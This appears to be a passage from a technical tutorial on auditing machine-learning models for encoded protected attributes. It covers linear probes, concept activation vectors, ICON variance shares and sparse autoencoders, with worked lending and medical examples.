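# Auditing AI models for encoded protected attributes with concept decompositions

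## What it means for a model to encode a protected attribute

A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race, sex, age or religion, that the law restricts as a basis for treating people differently. Organisations that use machine-learning models to lend, hire or diagnose often want to show that a model does not depend on such an attribute. An auditor with access to the model's internals can look for the attribute directly in the numbers the model computes between input and decision.

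Suppose a lender deletes the race field from every application before training a model to predict which applicants will repay. The model still receives surname, postcode, income, employer and the price of the house, and where neighbourhoods are segregated, a few of these together predict race quite well. *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011) called this "redundant encoding" and listed it among the ways to defeat "fairness through blindness", the practice of ignoring the protected field. The redundancy can do harm even if nobody at the lender has noticed it.

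Deleting the race field doesn't settle whether a model encodes race. In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) gave four language models 8,373 real US mortgage applications with no race field. Each application was submitted twice with identical finances, once with two figures describing its own neighbourhood (majority-Black, majority-Hispanic or with many Asian residents) and once with those of a mostly White neighbourhood in the same metropolitan area. Llama-3.1-8B denied 54.7% of applications from Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, but 34.0% of the same applications with the White neighbourhood's figures. Mistral-7B showed almost no gap. One of the two figures was the neighbourhood's minority share, an explicit racial cue, and a lender that removed it too would still leave a fainter one. But the two models behaved differently on the same inputs, so inspecting the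 list of input fields could not have predicted which model would show the large gap.

### Layers, representations and probes

A neural network computes in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, combines them using weights learned in training, applies a simple non-linear function and passes a new list to the next layer. The list a layer produces for an applicant is that applicant's representation at that layer, and its entries are the activations. The last layer is simpler. It multiplies each number from the layer before it by a weight and adds up the results to get a prediction (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2021, *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection*). In the chest X-ray network they studied, the next-to-last layer held 1,024 numbers, none of which came with a label such as "income" or "race".

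Each applicant's list of 1,024 numbers is a point in a space with 1,024 dimensions. A direction in that space is a fixed way of changing the numbers, such as raising the first a little and lowering the second a lot. A weighted sum of the numbers measures how far along a direction an applicant lies. If Black applicants tend to lie further along some direction than White applicants do, then position along that direction carries information about race.

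An auditor can test whether a representation contains information about the attribute by training a probe, a classifier that predicts the attribute from the representation. For the lender's model, the auditor would record the representations of several thousand applicants whose race is known, fit the probe on some of them and test it on the rest. A linear probe can use only a weighted sum of the representation's coordinates, so training it amounts to finding one direction in the representation that predicts the attribute well.

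The usual score is the AUROC, the probability that the probe ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. Accuracy is a worse measure because, in a pool that is 90% White, a probe that always predicts "White" is 90% accurate even though its AUROC is 0.5.

Probes often recover the protected attribute. In *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) trained ordinary models on five tabular datasets and two chest X-ray tasks, without the protected attribute as an input. On versions of the data in which they had widened the gap in base rates between groups, their best probes recovered the attribute with AUROCs from 0.63 (a Taiwanese credit dataset) to 0.98 (the X-rays).

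### Three claims that come apart

An auditor who reports that the lender's model is "free of race" might mean any of three things, which the law treats differently. "No encoding" means that the model's representation carries no information about race. "No use" means that changing what the representation holds about race does not change the model's decisions. "No gap" means that outcomes do not differ between racial groups.

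Suppose the representation has two numbers, a repayment-history score and a guess at race based on the surname, and the last layer gives the guess a weight of zero. A probe can easily recover race, but overwriting the guess with any value changes no decision. The model therefore encodes race without using it. Su and Zhang (2026), in *Encoding, Decodability, and Use*, use the same construction to prove the general point.

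Suppose 100 Black and 100 White applicants apply for loans. Based on finances alone, the model would approve 70 of the Black applicants and 60 of the White applicants. Instead, it subtracts points from the Black applicants' scores and approves 60 from each group. There is no gap in approval rates, but ten Black applicants are denied loans because of their race.

Approval rates can differ between groups even when the layer the auditor examined doesn't encode the protected attribute, meaning that the representation has exactly the same distribution in both groups. This requires something to enter after that layer, such as a stricter cutoff that the lender's software applies at branches in certain districts. If the decision depends only on the representation, Parikh and colleagues show that it is also independent of the attribute, so approval rates must match, though error rates can still differ.

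Real models can also produce equal outcomes while representing groups differently. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) wrote 1,500 pairs of synthetic mortgage applications that differed only in whether the applicant's name was typical of Black or of White Americans. The language model Gemma-3-12B approved both sets at equal rates. Yet the average difference between their representations grew from layer to layer almost to the end, and when the researchers added an amplified copy of that difference at the middle layers, many decisions flipped. This shows that the model can act on the information once it is amplified, but not that it was doing so before the intervention.

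An audit's result also depends on which outcome the auditor counts. In the study by Agarwal and colleagues, Mistral-7B had almost no gap in denials. But when it denied both versions of an application, it gave significantly more reasons for denying the minority-neighbourhood version in 12 of 15 combinations of state and group.

A gap between groups in a model's outputs is weak evidence that the model uses the protected attribute. In *Predictably Unequal?*, Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022) predicted default on US mortgages and considered two explanations for why machine learning affects racial groups unequally. The model might reconstruct the excluded characteristic from the permitted ones, which they call "triangulation", or a more flexible model might fit the link between finances and default more closely. Their summary on VoxEU names flexibility as the main source. This result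 may not carry over from mortgage default models to a language model that reads names.

The claim that a model does not use race has no definite meaning until someone specifies what to change and what to hold fixed, and no experiment removes this difficulty. Suppose a model approves applicants on income alone, in a population where incomes differ by race. Income is then statistically informative about race. If the auditor counts income as information about race, changing it changes decisions and the claim fails. If the auditor counts only the information about race that the representation contains beyond income, the claim holds.

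### Encoding and its two narrower relatives

Write $A$ for the attribute, $X$ for the input, $Z$ for the representation and $Y$ for the task label, here whether the applicant repaid. $Z$ and $A$ are statistically independent when $Z$ has the same distribution in every group:

$$P(Z \in S \mid A = a) = P(Z \in S) \quad \text{for every group } a \text{ and every set } S.$$

A model encodes the attribute $A$ when $Z$ and $A$ are not independent, which means that some function of $Z$, possibly a complex one, predicts $A$ better than a guess that ignores $Z$. Parikh and colleagues define encoding this way. Su and Zhang use nearly the same definition, but require the mutual information $I(A;Z)$, the average reduction in uncertainty about $A$ from learning $Z$, to exceed a threshold.

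The definition deliberately doesn't require the model to have a separate concept of race. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) describes a parallel case from linguistics, in which a probe for grammatical category may succeed by detecting which word is present, since particular words tend to belong to particular categories. A race probe on the lender's model may likewise be detecting the neighbourhood, and the model would still count as encoding race.

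Linear decodability is a stricter condition, which requires that a weighted sum of the activations predict the attribute. A representation can fully encode the attribute without meeting it. Suppose the representation is a single number, equal to 0 for every White applicant and to +1 or −1, with equal probability, for every Black applicant. A weighted sum ranks a random Black applicant above a random White one exactly half the time, so a linear probe has an AUROC of 0.5. A linear probe on the square of the number has an AUROC of 1.

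Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, set out a measure that covers both cases. Fix a family $V$ of permitted predictors. Let $H_V(A)$ be the lowest average log loss that any of them reaches without seeing $Z$, and $H_V(A \mid Z)$ the lowest with it. The usable information is the difference,

$$I_V(Z \to A) = H_V(A) - H_V(A \mid Z).$$

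This quantity is ordinary mutual information when $V$ is unrestricted, and it measures linear decodability when $V$ contains only linear predictors. Auditors who find no encoding of an attribute therefore always need to state which family of predictors they used.

The other narrower notion is dependence given the task label. The auditor compares the distribution of $Z$ across groups, first among applicants who repaid and then among those who defaulted. If the distributions match in both comparisons, $Z$ is independent of $A$ given $Y$, and any information about race in the representation comes entirely from groups repaying at different rates. For example, if 80% of White and 40% of Black applicants repay, and the representation is only a perfect forecast of repayment, 1 or 0, a race probe on that number gets an AUROC of 0.70 across all applicants and 0.5 within each label.

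### What the input and the task already settle

The lender's model computes $Z$ from $X$ by a fixed calculation, so $Z$ cannot contain more information about race than the application did. This is the data-processing inequality, $I(A;Z) \le I(A;X)$. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) applied it to language models in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* and concluded that, as long as no two sentences get identical vectors, a sentence's vector holds exactly as much information about any property as the sentence does.

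Computation can change how accessible the information is. *Conditional probing* (2021) gives the example of an encrypted message, from which a linear predictor gets almost no information until some function decrypts it, and a good deal afterward. Surnames are somewhat similar, since no weighted sum of a surname's letters gives race, but a language model may map the surname to a position along a single direction that represents race.

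A probe may succeed more because of information in the data than because of anything the model learned in training. When Glocker and colleagues probed their disease-detection network for race, they got AUROCs between 0.78 and 0.80, depending on the group. An untrained network with random weights gave 0.67 to 0.75. An auditor who probes only the trained model could easily conclude that training produced information that was already in the X-ray. The auditor can check for this by running the same probe on the raw input or on an untrained copy of the model.

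The task sets a limit from the other side. If the model forecasts repayment perfectly, then one can compute $Y$ from $Z$. If $Y$ is associated with $A$, then $Z$ must be as well, and no training method can avoid it. There is a version for imperfect models too. Let $\pi_0$ and $\pi_1$ be the repayment rates in two groups, and suppose the representation is independent of group, so that the model approves the same share $r$ of each. In a group where the share $\pi$ repays, a model that approves $r$ must be wrong about at least $|r - \pi|$ of the applicants. Adding the two groups' error rates $e_0$ and $e_1$ gives

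$$e_0 + e_1 \ge |\pi_0 - \pi_1|.$$

With repayment rates of 80% and 40%, the two error rates sum to at least 40 percentage points. Parikh and colleagues measured a drop in performance on a Dutch dataset. When they reduced the AUROC of that dataset's equivalent of the race-or-sex probe from 0.77 to 0.52, the model's AUROC on its own task fell from 0.90 to 0.71. When they removed only the dependence that remained within each label, the model's AUROC on its task was 0.89.

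This argument gives a lender only a limited defence. Real credit models are far from perfect. The default model in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (2024), built on data from an online lending platform, had an AUROC of 0.73. When a model's errors exceed the minimum set by the inequality, the inequality gives no reason to think the encoding is unavoidable. Models also tend to encode much more than the task requires. On Adult, a census dataset for predicting income, Parikh and colleagues' probes reached 0.99 among people with the same label, which differences in base rates cannot explain. If the labels reflect past discrimination, even predicting them perfectly would not justify the encoding.

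### What the auditor needs, and the order of the work

The auditor needs access to the model's weights, or at least to recorded activations. Recorded activations are enough for a probe, but not for testing whether the model uses the attribute, which requires altering a representation and running the rest of the network on the result.

The auditor also needs a large enough sample from the population on which the lender will deploy the model. Parikh and colleagues point out that whether a probe can recover the attribute depends on the evaluation data as well as on the model. If repayment rates shift in one group, a representation that was independent of race can become dependent on it, even if the model's weights stay the same. Sample size matters because a probe may find nothing for any of three reasons listed by Su and Zhang: the signal is absent, the probe is too weak, or there are too few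 data. In their own audit of a drone-recognition benchmark, the smallest correlation they could have detected reliably was 0.599, so the 0.080 they observed was inconclusive.

Attribute labels are often the hardest to get. *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes* (2026) cites privacy, legal and data-collection constraints, and *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) examines how to assess lending disparities when nobody has recorded the protected class. The online lending platform had no race field, so the researchers imputed race from names and geography with a standard method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding. Imputed labels may be tolerable in an outcome audit, but they are awkward in an encoding audit because a probe fitted to them partly measures whether the model encodes surname and address, which it almost certainly does. Recorded labels also have limits.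 *Vectors Are Not Neutral* (2026) reports a probe that recovered gender from a language model's representations of health records with 76.9% accuracy, against 50% by chance, and cautions that the label is an administrative entry and not a full account of anyone's sex or gender.

With these in hand, the audit extends a two-stage check that Du, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness in Deep Learning*, described: establish whether the network has captured the attribute, then measure how much it contributes to the prediction. For the lender's model the full order is:

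1. Decompose. Choose a layer and write each applicant's representation as a sum of parts plus a remainder. The parts may be single directions or the units of a sparse autoencoder, a network that rebuilds the representation from a few active units at a time.
2. Match parts to the attribute. Score each part by how well it separates the racial groups, within each repayment label as well as overall.
3. Test influence. Remove or alter the matching parts, run the rest of the network and count the decisions that change.
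4. Look for proxies, meaning features other than race that both predict it and influence the decision. Postcode is the obvious suspect.
5. State a guarantee: a bound, with a stated confidence, on how well any predictor in a named class could recover race in the sampled population. The bound has to cover the whole representation, remainder included, because race may sit in what the decomposition failed to capture.

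## Probes, concept directions and shares of variance

The simplest decomposition splits a representation into one direction that tracks race and a remainder. A linear probe supplies such a direction.

### Finding a direction

The auditor first records each applicant's representation $z$ at a chosen layer, and the choice of layer can matter. In *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, Hai and Li (2026) probed every layer of two small language models for gender, race, religion and age. On text where only some sentences mentioned a group, the last layer never gave the best probe, and layer 1 or 2 gave the best one in five of the eight combinations of model and attribute.

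When the auditor sets applicants aside for testing, each person's records have to stay on the same side of the split, or the probe can score well by recognising individuals. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues, 2025) splits its data by patient for this reason.

On the remaining applicants the auditor fits a logistic regression, with $a = 1$ for Black applicants and $a = 0$ for White applicants:

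$$P(a = 1 \mid z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot z + b)}}.$$

The weight vector $w$ is perpendicular to the boundary between the two predicted groups. Dividing it by its length gives a direction, which Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, named a concept activation vector, or CAV:

$$v = \frac{w}{\lVert w \rVert}.$$

A cheaper method skips the regression and subtracts one group's mean representation from the other's:

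$$v = \frac{\mu_1 - \mu_0}{\lVert \mu_1 - \mu_0 \rVert}.$$

Either way, the auditor computes $v \cdot z$ for each held-out applicant and reports the AUROC.

The difference in means and the best linear probe generally give different directions. Suppose that the data are normally distributed within each racial group, that two coordinates each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8 within groups, and that the group means differ by 1 on the first coordinate and not at all on the second. The difference in means points along the first coordinate and has an AUROC of 0.76. Hai and Li's formula for the best linear probe, $w \propto \Sigma^{-1}(\mu_1 - \mu_0)$ with $\Sigma$ the covariance within groups, gives a direction proportional to $(1, -0.8)$ and an AUROC of 0.88. The probe detects race better because subtracting some of the second coordinate cancels noise in the first, but its direction then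 includes a coordinate that contains no information about race by itself.

Linear probes often do well on real models. In *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, Askari and Golnari (2026) probed three image encoders' representations of chest X-rays from 15,000 patients, scoring each patient with a probe that had not trained on that patient. AUROCs ranged from 0.89 to 1.00 for sex, 0.78 to 0.90 for age and 0.68 to 0.78 for race. DINOv2, a general-purpose encoder, reached 0.98 for sex and 0.76 for race.

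Hai and Li measured how much such scores depend on the audit data. They built 680 sentences per attribute in which every sentence names a group ("White person", "Black person"), and linear probes on six language models all scored 1.00. When only 30% of sentences named a group, the same models scored between 0.67 and 0.73. The arithmetic is simple. If a share $\alpha$ of sentences carries a marker, and the probe separates marked sentences perfectly, then it ranks a random pair correctly whenever at least one member is marked, and guesses otherwise:

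$$\text{AUROC} = \alpha^2 + 2\alpha(1 - \alpha) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - \alpha)^2.$$

With $\alpha = 0.3$ this ceiling is 0.755, and the fitted probes scored slightly below it because they had only 300 sentences. Under Hai and Li's assumptions, non-linear probes cannot exceed it either. An auditor who tests the lender's model on applications with racially distinctive names would therefore learn little about how much it encodes the race of ordinary applicants.

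A low score may only reflect a small sample, and repeating the cross-validation doesn't add data. Hai and Li ran their pipeline on pure noise with five random splits and treated the five results as independent. Their false-positive rate was 22% to 37%, instead of the intended 5%.

### From a direction to a sensitivity score

Kim and colleagues wanted to know whether a concept matters to the model's output. Let $h(z)$ be the score that the rest of the network computes from the representation, here the score for approval. The sensitivity of applicant $x$'s score to the concept is the rate at which it changes as the representation moves along the CAV:

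$$S(x) = \nabla h(z) \cdot v.$$

The gradient $\nabla h(z)$ is the direction in which the approval score rises fastest, so $S$ measures how well the two directions align. A negative $S$ means that a small step toward "Black" lowers the approval score. Kim and colleagues define the TCAV score of a class as the fraction of its inputs with positive sensitivity.

Any two sets of examples produce a CAV, even two random sets. To guard against meaningless directions, Kim and colleagues refit the CAV many times, typically 500, against different random examples, and keep the concept only if the TCAV scores differ consistently from 0.5. In two widely used image classifiers, they found the concept "female" highly relevant to the class "apron" and a race concept relevant to "ping-pong ball", though neither network's training labels included gender or race.

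Any fault in the direction carries over to the score. In the earlier example, where the two coordinates have a correlation of 0.8, suppose that the model's approval score is the second coordinate, which has the same distribution in both racial groups. The sensitivity along the difference in means is zero, which is correct because race makes no difference to the approval scores. Along the probe's direction, the sensitivity is −0.62 for every applicant, and refitting the probe would give nearly the same number each time, so the significance test would not catch the error. Some researchers prefer the difference in means for this kind of reason. *ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) calls the difference-in-means version CAV-signal and the regression version CAV-classic.

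TCAV scores are also crude when the layers that follow are simple. If $h$ is a weighted sum, as in a network's last layer, the gradient is the same for every applicant and the TCAV score can only be 0 or 1. The score depends only on the sign of $S$, although the size of $S$ would give the auditor more information.

### An attribute that a fitted linear probe misses

Suppose four representations, $(1, 1)$, $(-1, -1)$, $(1, -1)$ and $(-1, 1)$, are equally common, and the attribute is present when the two coordinates have the same sign. The representations with the attribute, $(1, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$, have mean $(0, 0)$, and so do the two without it. The difference in means is therefore the zero vector, which cannot be normalised to give a direction.

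A logistic probe fares no better. *LEACE* (2023) proves that if every group has the same mean representation, no linear predictor achieves a lower expected loss than a constant, for any loss that is convex in the prediction. The proof takes two steps. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a convex loss over a group is at least the loss at the group's average prediction. A linear predictor's average prediction over a group equals its prediction at the group's mean, and here both groups have mean zero. Writing $\ell$ for the loss, this gives

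$$\mathbb{E}\,\ell(w \cdot z + b,\, a) \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\ell(b, 1) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\ell(b, 0),$$

and the right-hand side is what the constant $b$ achieves alone. The fitted logistic probe therefore returns a probability of 0.5 for all four points. Yet the product of the coordinates is +1 whenever the attribute is present and −1 whenever it is absent, so a probe that receives the product as an extra input recovers the attribute exactly. Checking the coordinates one at a time would fail too, since each has the same distribution in both groups.

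The theorem covers probes fitted with a convex loss, but a linear rule set by hand can do better. The rule "present if the coordinates sum to more than 1" classifies $(1, 1)$, $(1, -1)$ and $(-1, 1)$ correctly and only $(-1, -1)$ wrongly, so its accuracy is 75%. An auditor therefore cannot conclude from a failed logistic probe that no linear classifier beats chance.

For an attribute with two groups, *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) derives from the theorem that if projecting away a single direction removes everything such probes can recover, that direction must be the difference in means.

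### Are protected attributes linear in practice?

In some medical models, a small nonlinear network recovers a protected attribute much better than a linear probe does. Sourget and colleagues trained three kinds of probe, including a linear probe and a network with one hidden layer, on six models that match chest X-rays with written reports. For race on BioViL, the linear probe had an AUROC of 0.45 and the small network 0.70. For sex on MedCLIP, the linear probe scored 0.59 and the small network 0.94, so an auditor using only the linear probe would have reported almost no encoding of sex, even though the small network recovers it easily. Other models showed no such gap. For race on CXR-CLIP, the linear probe scored 0.82 and the small network 0.80.

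*Linearity of Sensitive Concepts in Language Models*, presented by Schröder, Vaquet and Hammer at ESANN in April 2026, is the broadest comparison of linear and nonlinear probes for language models. They trained a linear layer and a one-hidden-layer network to detect identity groups from the last hidden states of eleven model families, on eight datasets. Across all models and datasets, the linear layer did slightly better, by a statistically significant 0.08 standard deviations. They conclude that a linear classifier is generally the right first choice.

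The exceptions include large advantages for the small network on Jigsaw, a dataset of online comments (0.47 standard deviations), and on TwitterAAE, whose tweets have labels for African American English (0.55). The small network also did better on representations from all the DeBERTa models and Llama-3.2-1B. Overfitting doesn't fully explain the advantage on Jigsaw, because networks trained there also beat linear layers when Schröder and colleagues tested both on other datasets. Jigsaw has 10 to 20 times as many training samples as the two other hate-speech datasets. Networks trained on one of those smaller datasets transferred worse than linear layers did. So part of the apparent linearity may come from small datasets, which have too little data for a more flexible probe to show an advantage.

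Another reason for caution in applying this result to the lender is that most of these datasets label groups that a text mentions or attacks, or take gender from pronouns. Those tasks are easier than inferring the race of someone who never states it. TwitterAAE is closer to the lender's case because the cue is how a person writes, and the non-linear probe did better on it. That evidence is thin, though, because training on that dataset never converged for many models.

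### Directions that mix in correlated concepts

A successful probe can also mislead. If Black and White applicants in the audit sample repay at different rates, a representation of repayment predicts race, and a race probe will use it. This still counts as encoding race under the definition in the previous section. But the probe misleads an auditor who treats its direction as the model's representation of race and computes sensitivities along it.

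A probe for race can use repayment even when the representation has a separate coordinate that gives race perfectly, as Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*. Their result concerns classifiers that maximise the margin, the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest data point. Logistic regression approaches the same solution on perfectly separable data if training runs long enough.

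An example with four applicants shows the mechanism. The first coordinate represents race and the second repayment. Two Black applicants sit at $(1, 1)$ and $(3, -1)$, and two White applicants at $(-1, -1)$ and $(-3, 1)$. The first coordinate alone separates the groups with a margin of 1. Tilting the direction by 45 degrees, so that both coordinates get equal weight, raises the margin to 1.41, because the two applicants nearest the boundary differ on repayment as well as race. Training therefore selects the tilted direction, although repayment has no overall association with race in this sample and does not improve accuracy. Kumar and colleagues prove that, in general, if the unrelated features also separate the groups among the points nearest the boundary, the fitted probe gives those features some weight.

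The difference in means would have excluded repayment here, since both groups average zero on it. But when the groups differ in average repayment, as they would in most loan data, the difference in means includes it. Rane and colleagues describe a case from a dataset of celebrity photographs, where beards and neckties appear almost exclusively on men. The CAVs for the two concepts pointed in nearly the same direction, and pushing an image generator toward "necktie" also added facial hair.

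As a partial remedy, Kumar and colleagues suggest fitting the probe within a single task label, here only among applicants who repaid or only among those who defaulted. This breaks the link between race and repayment, but does not address the correlation of race with income, postcode or any other concept.

### ICON: dividing up the variance

Rane and colleagues argue that probes and CAVs go wrong because they analyse one concept at a time. Their method, ICON (Independent Canonical Concepts), analyses all the labelled concepts and the outcome together and estimates how much of a layer's variance each accounts for.

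Let $H$ hold the representations of the audit sample, one row per applicant, and let $C$ hold the concepts and the outcome, one column each. ICON standardises every column and then applies partial least squares, which finds unit vectors $u$ and $v$ that maximise the covariance between $Hu$, a weighted sum of activations, and $Cv$, a weighted sum of concepts. It then subtracts from each matrix the part that the matrix's own weighted sum explains and repeats on the remainder, stopping when a new pair of sums would account for less than 1% of the total squared covariance between the two matrices.

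Write $h_i$ for the activation sum of the $i$-th pair. Its contribution is

$$\text{share}_i = \frac{\lVert \gamma_i \rVert^2 \, \mathrm{Var}(h_i)\, R_i^2}{\mathrm{Var}(H)},$$

where $\gamma_i$ records how strongly each activation follows $h_i$, and $R_i^2$ is the fraction of the variance in $h_i$ that a regression on all the concepts explains. Whatever these shares leave over is the unexplained share. The explained and unexplained shares add to 1 at every layer, which makes layers comparable.

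Each pair still mixes several concepts, so ICON divides the pair's share of variance among them. It ranks the concepts by their squared weights in $v$ and adds them to a regression for $h_i$ one at a time, crediting each with only the additional variance it explains. Suppose $h_i$ depends on race alone, race explains half of its variance, and postcode has a correlation of 0.8 with race. Postcode alone would explain 32% of the variance. ICON ranks race first, so it assigns 50% to race and 0% to postcode.

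Rane and colleagues tested ICON on simulated images for which they knew the true importance of each concept. Of 100 candidate concepts, 15 influenced the images and 85 did not, though many of the 85 were correlated with concepts that did. Across 90 trained networks, they compared how each method divided importance among the concepts with the true division, on a scale from 0 (exact agreement) to 1 (complete disagreement). ICON's error was 0.34 and 0.22 at two internal layers, while the best of seven alternatives at each layer had errors of 0.52 and 0.39. At the network's final output, partial $R^2$, an ordinary regression measure, had a slightly lower error than ICON (0.14 against 0.15). True importance was measured as a share of variance, which puts probes and CAVs at a disadvantage because their scores are in other units. But the best alternatives at the internal layers also measured shares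 of variance, so the difference in units does not explain ICON's lead over them.

The skin-cancer experiment tests whether a method wrongly reports that a model uses a concept it never learned. Rane and colleagues removed every example of a microscope-lens artifact from a classifier's training images, then audited the classifier on images where they had pasted the artifact onto 10% to 90% of the melanomas. ICON's figure for the artifact stayed under 1% in the last two layers at every proportion. The linear probe's score rose with the correlation in the audit data, reaching up to 12% of the total importance. In models trained with the artifact, ICON's figure at the output rose to 43% as the models came to depend on it.

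The probe was wrong about what the model relies on, but it may well have measured encoding correctly, because a layer that separates melanomas from other lesions also predicts an artifact that appears mostly on melanomas.

In a brain-imaging case, nobody knew in advance which concepts the network relied on. It used scans from the UK Biobank, a large health study, to distinguish people who reported binge drinking at least weekly from people who reported never doing so. Its accuracy was 60.0%, against 50% by chance. ICON attributed more of the final output to sex than to any other concept, and almost nothing to binge drinking once it had accounted for sex. The linear probe also ranked sex highly, but it flagged binge drinking and several health measures as well. When Rane and colleagues retrained the network on a sample in which sex and drinking were uncorrelated, accuracy fell to 53.3%, so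 most of its original advantage over chance had depended on that correlation.

### Why a small share does not show absence

Giving shared variance to the strongest contributor suits Rane and colleagues' purpose, which is to screen for shortcuts without too many false alarms. An auditor who wants to certify that a model doesn't encode race is more worried about missing it. Suppose the model's output is 0.55 times a postcode score plus 0.45 times race plus noise, with both concepts standardised and a correlation of 0.8 between them. Postcode has the slightly larger weight, so it is ranked first and gets 92% of the explained variance, leaving race with 8%. If the two coefficients were swapped, race would get 92%, even though the model would use it only slightly more heavily. The outcome is ranked alongside the other concepts, so if repayment ranks ahead of race, it is credited with the variance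 they share.

An attribute can also account for a tiny share of variance even when it is perfectly recoverable. If one of a layer's 1,024 numbers is an exact copy of race and the others are unrelated to it, race accounts for about 0.1% of the standardised variance, while a linear probe scores an AUROC of 1. In Rane and colleagues' results for a network that predicts age from brain scans, ICON attributed a 0.4% share to the scan date and about 0.1% each to reaction time and drinking frequency. In a separate statistical test, the predictions depended on all three, even after accounting for age and the other concepts in the test.

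The unexplained share was about 80% or more at every hidden layer of the skin-cancer models, and at the output it was still 55% in the clean model and 42% in one that had learned the artifact. ICON is a linear method, so this share includes any concept that the layer encodes non-linearly. In the four-point example, the attribute has zero covariance with both coordinates, so ICON would give it a share of zero and report all of the variance as unexplained. A large unexplained share is not evidence that race is present, since most of it may be unrelated to race. But it does mean that a small share for race covers only the part of the layer that the supplied concepts explain linearly. Rane and colleagues note that ICON cannot distinguish non-linear encoding from concepts missing from the list, or identify the missing concepts.

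## Matrix factors and sparse autoencoders

Probes, concept directions and ICON all start from labelled examples, so they cannot detect a concept that nobody thought to label. The methods in this section first split the representation into parts without using labels. The auditor then uses race labels to find which parts track race.

### Factoring the embeddings

Jourdan, Béthune and colleagues (2023), in *TaCo*, did this with matrix factorisation. They started from RoBERTa, a language model that they had trained to predict which of 28 occupations a person has from a short online biography. Just before its decision layer, the model represents each biography by an embedding of 768 numbers. Stacking the embeddings as rows gives a matrix $H$, which they approximated with 20 factors:

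$$H \approx UW.$$

Each of the 20 rows of $W$ is a direction shared by all the biographies, and each row of $U$ gives the amount of each direction in one biography. Singular value decomposition finds these directions without using gender or occupation. The directions are orthogonal and together capture as much of $H$ as 20 directions can.

Labels come in when ranking the factors. Jourdan and colleagues trained one classifier to predict gender from the embeddings and another to predict occupation. They then multiplied each factor's coefficients by random numbers between 0 and 1 and measured how much the classifiers' outputs varied. The importance of factor $i$ is its total Sobol index,

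$$S_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(g \mid M_{-i})\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(g)},$$

where $g$ is the classifier's output and $M_{-i}$ stands for the random multipliers of all the other factors. The numerator is the variance that remains when only factor $i$ is free to vary, so the index includes the factor's interactions with the rest. Jourdan and colleagues removed the factors with the highest ratio of importance for gender to importance for occupation. They then retrained a small nonlinear network on what was left.

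They repeated this with 1 to 19 factors deleted. Deleting factors significantly reduced how well a nonlinear classifier could predict gender, while accuracy on occupation stayed high. This gave a better trade-off than removing explicit signs of gender, such as "he" and "she", from the biographies. A RoBERTa model trained on biographies without those signs could still predict gender with over 90% accuracy. Someone who knew only a person's occupation could guess gender correctly 62% of the time, so Jourdan and colleagues treat 62% as the floor for a model that predicts occupation accurately.

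To see what each factor contained, Jourdan and colleagues masked words in the biographies and recorded which ones changed the factor most. Factor 1 had an importance of 32% for gender and 5% for occupation, and it responded to pronouns such as "he" and "she". Factor 8 (16% and 12%) responded to professions with a large gender imbalance, such as dietitian and software engineer. Factor 19 (12% and 33%) was mostly about professors, who included roughly equal numbers of men and women. Factor 1 is easy to choose for deletion because it matters little for occupation, but factor 8 is useful for the task because it contains information about gendered occupations. They acknowledge that their method doesn't guarantee a clean separation between gender and occupation.

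They also argue that no classifier can recover the information in a deleted factor, because the factors are orthogonal. This is too strong, because orthogonality prevents a weighted sum of the remaining factors from reproducing the deleted one, but a nonlinear function may still recover part of it. Suppose one factor takes the values −1, 0 and 1 equally often, and another takes the values 1, −2 and 1 on the same inputs. The two are orthogonal, but the second is −2 exactly when the first is 0, so a classifier could use the second to identify those inputs after the first is deleted.

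The decomposition that best removes an attribute may be poor for explaining it. Jourdan and colleagues also tried principal component analysis, a close relative of singular value decomposition. It removed slightly more of the gender information that a nonlinear classifier could use, but the masking technique yielded no coherent interpretation of its components.

### How a sparse autoencoder splits a representation

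Matrix factorisation can produce at most 768 orthogonal directions from 768 numbers, and it represents every biography using all the directions it keeps. But many researchers think language models have far more concepts than dimensions, and that any given piece of text involves only a few of those concepts. A sparse autoencoder is designed to recover them by learning a dictionary with many more directions than there are dimensions and rebuilding each representation from a handful of those directions.

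Let $z$ be a representation and let $d_1, \dots, d_m$ be the dictionary. An encoder computes an activation $f_i$ for every direction, and a decoder adds up the directions in those proportions. In the form that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) give in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, with $W$, $b$ and $c$ learned in training,

$$f = \sigma\big(W(z - b) + c\big), \qquad \hat{z} = b + \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i\, d_i .$$

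A latent is a unit together with its direction. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) prefer "latent" to "feature" because a unit the autoencoder learns need not match a concept the language model uses. The reconstruction error is $e = z - \hat{z}$.

The function $\sigma$ sets most activations to zero, and researchers use three versions of it:

- ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Since this alone does not make the activations sparse enough, the training loss includes a penalty on their total size: $\lVert z - \hat{z} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i|$. The penalty has the side effect of shrinking all the activations, including the ones that should be large.
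- TopK keeps the $k$ largest activations and sets the rest to zero. The loss is just the squared error.
- JumpReLU gives each latent its own threshold and sets anything below it to zero. The loss adds a penalty on the number of active latents: $\lVert z - \hat{z} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_0$. Unlike TopK, it lets that number differ from one input to the next.

For a small example, take a representation of four numbers, $z = (3, 5, 2, 1)$, and set the offset $b$ to zero. Suppose three latents are active, with activations 5, 1 and 2:

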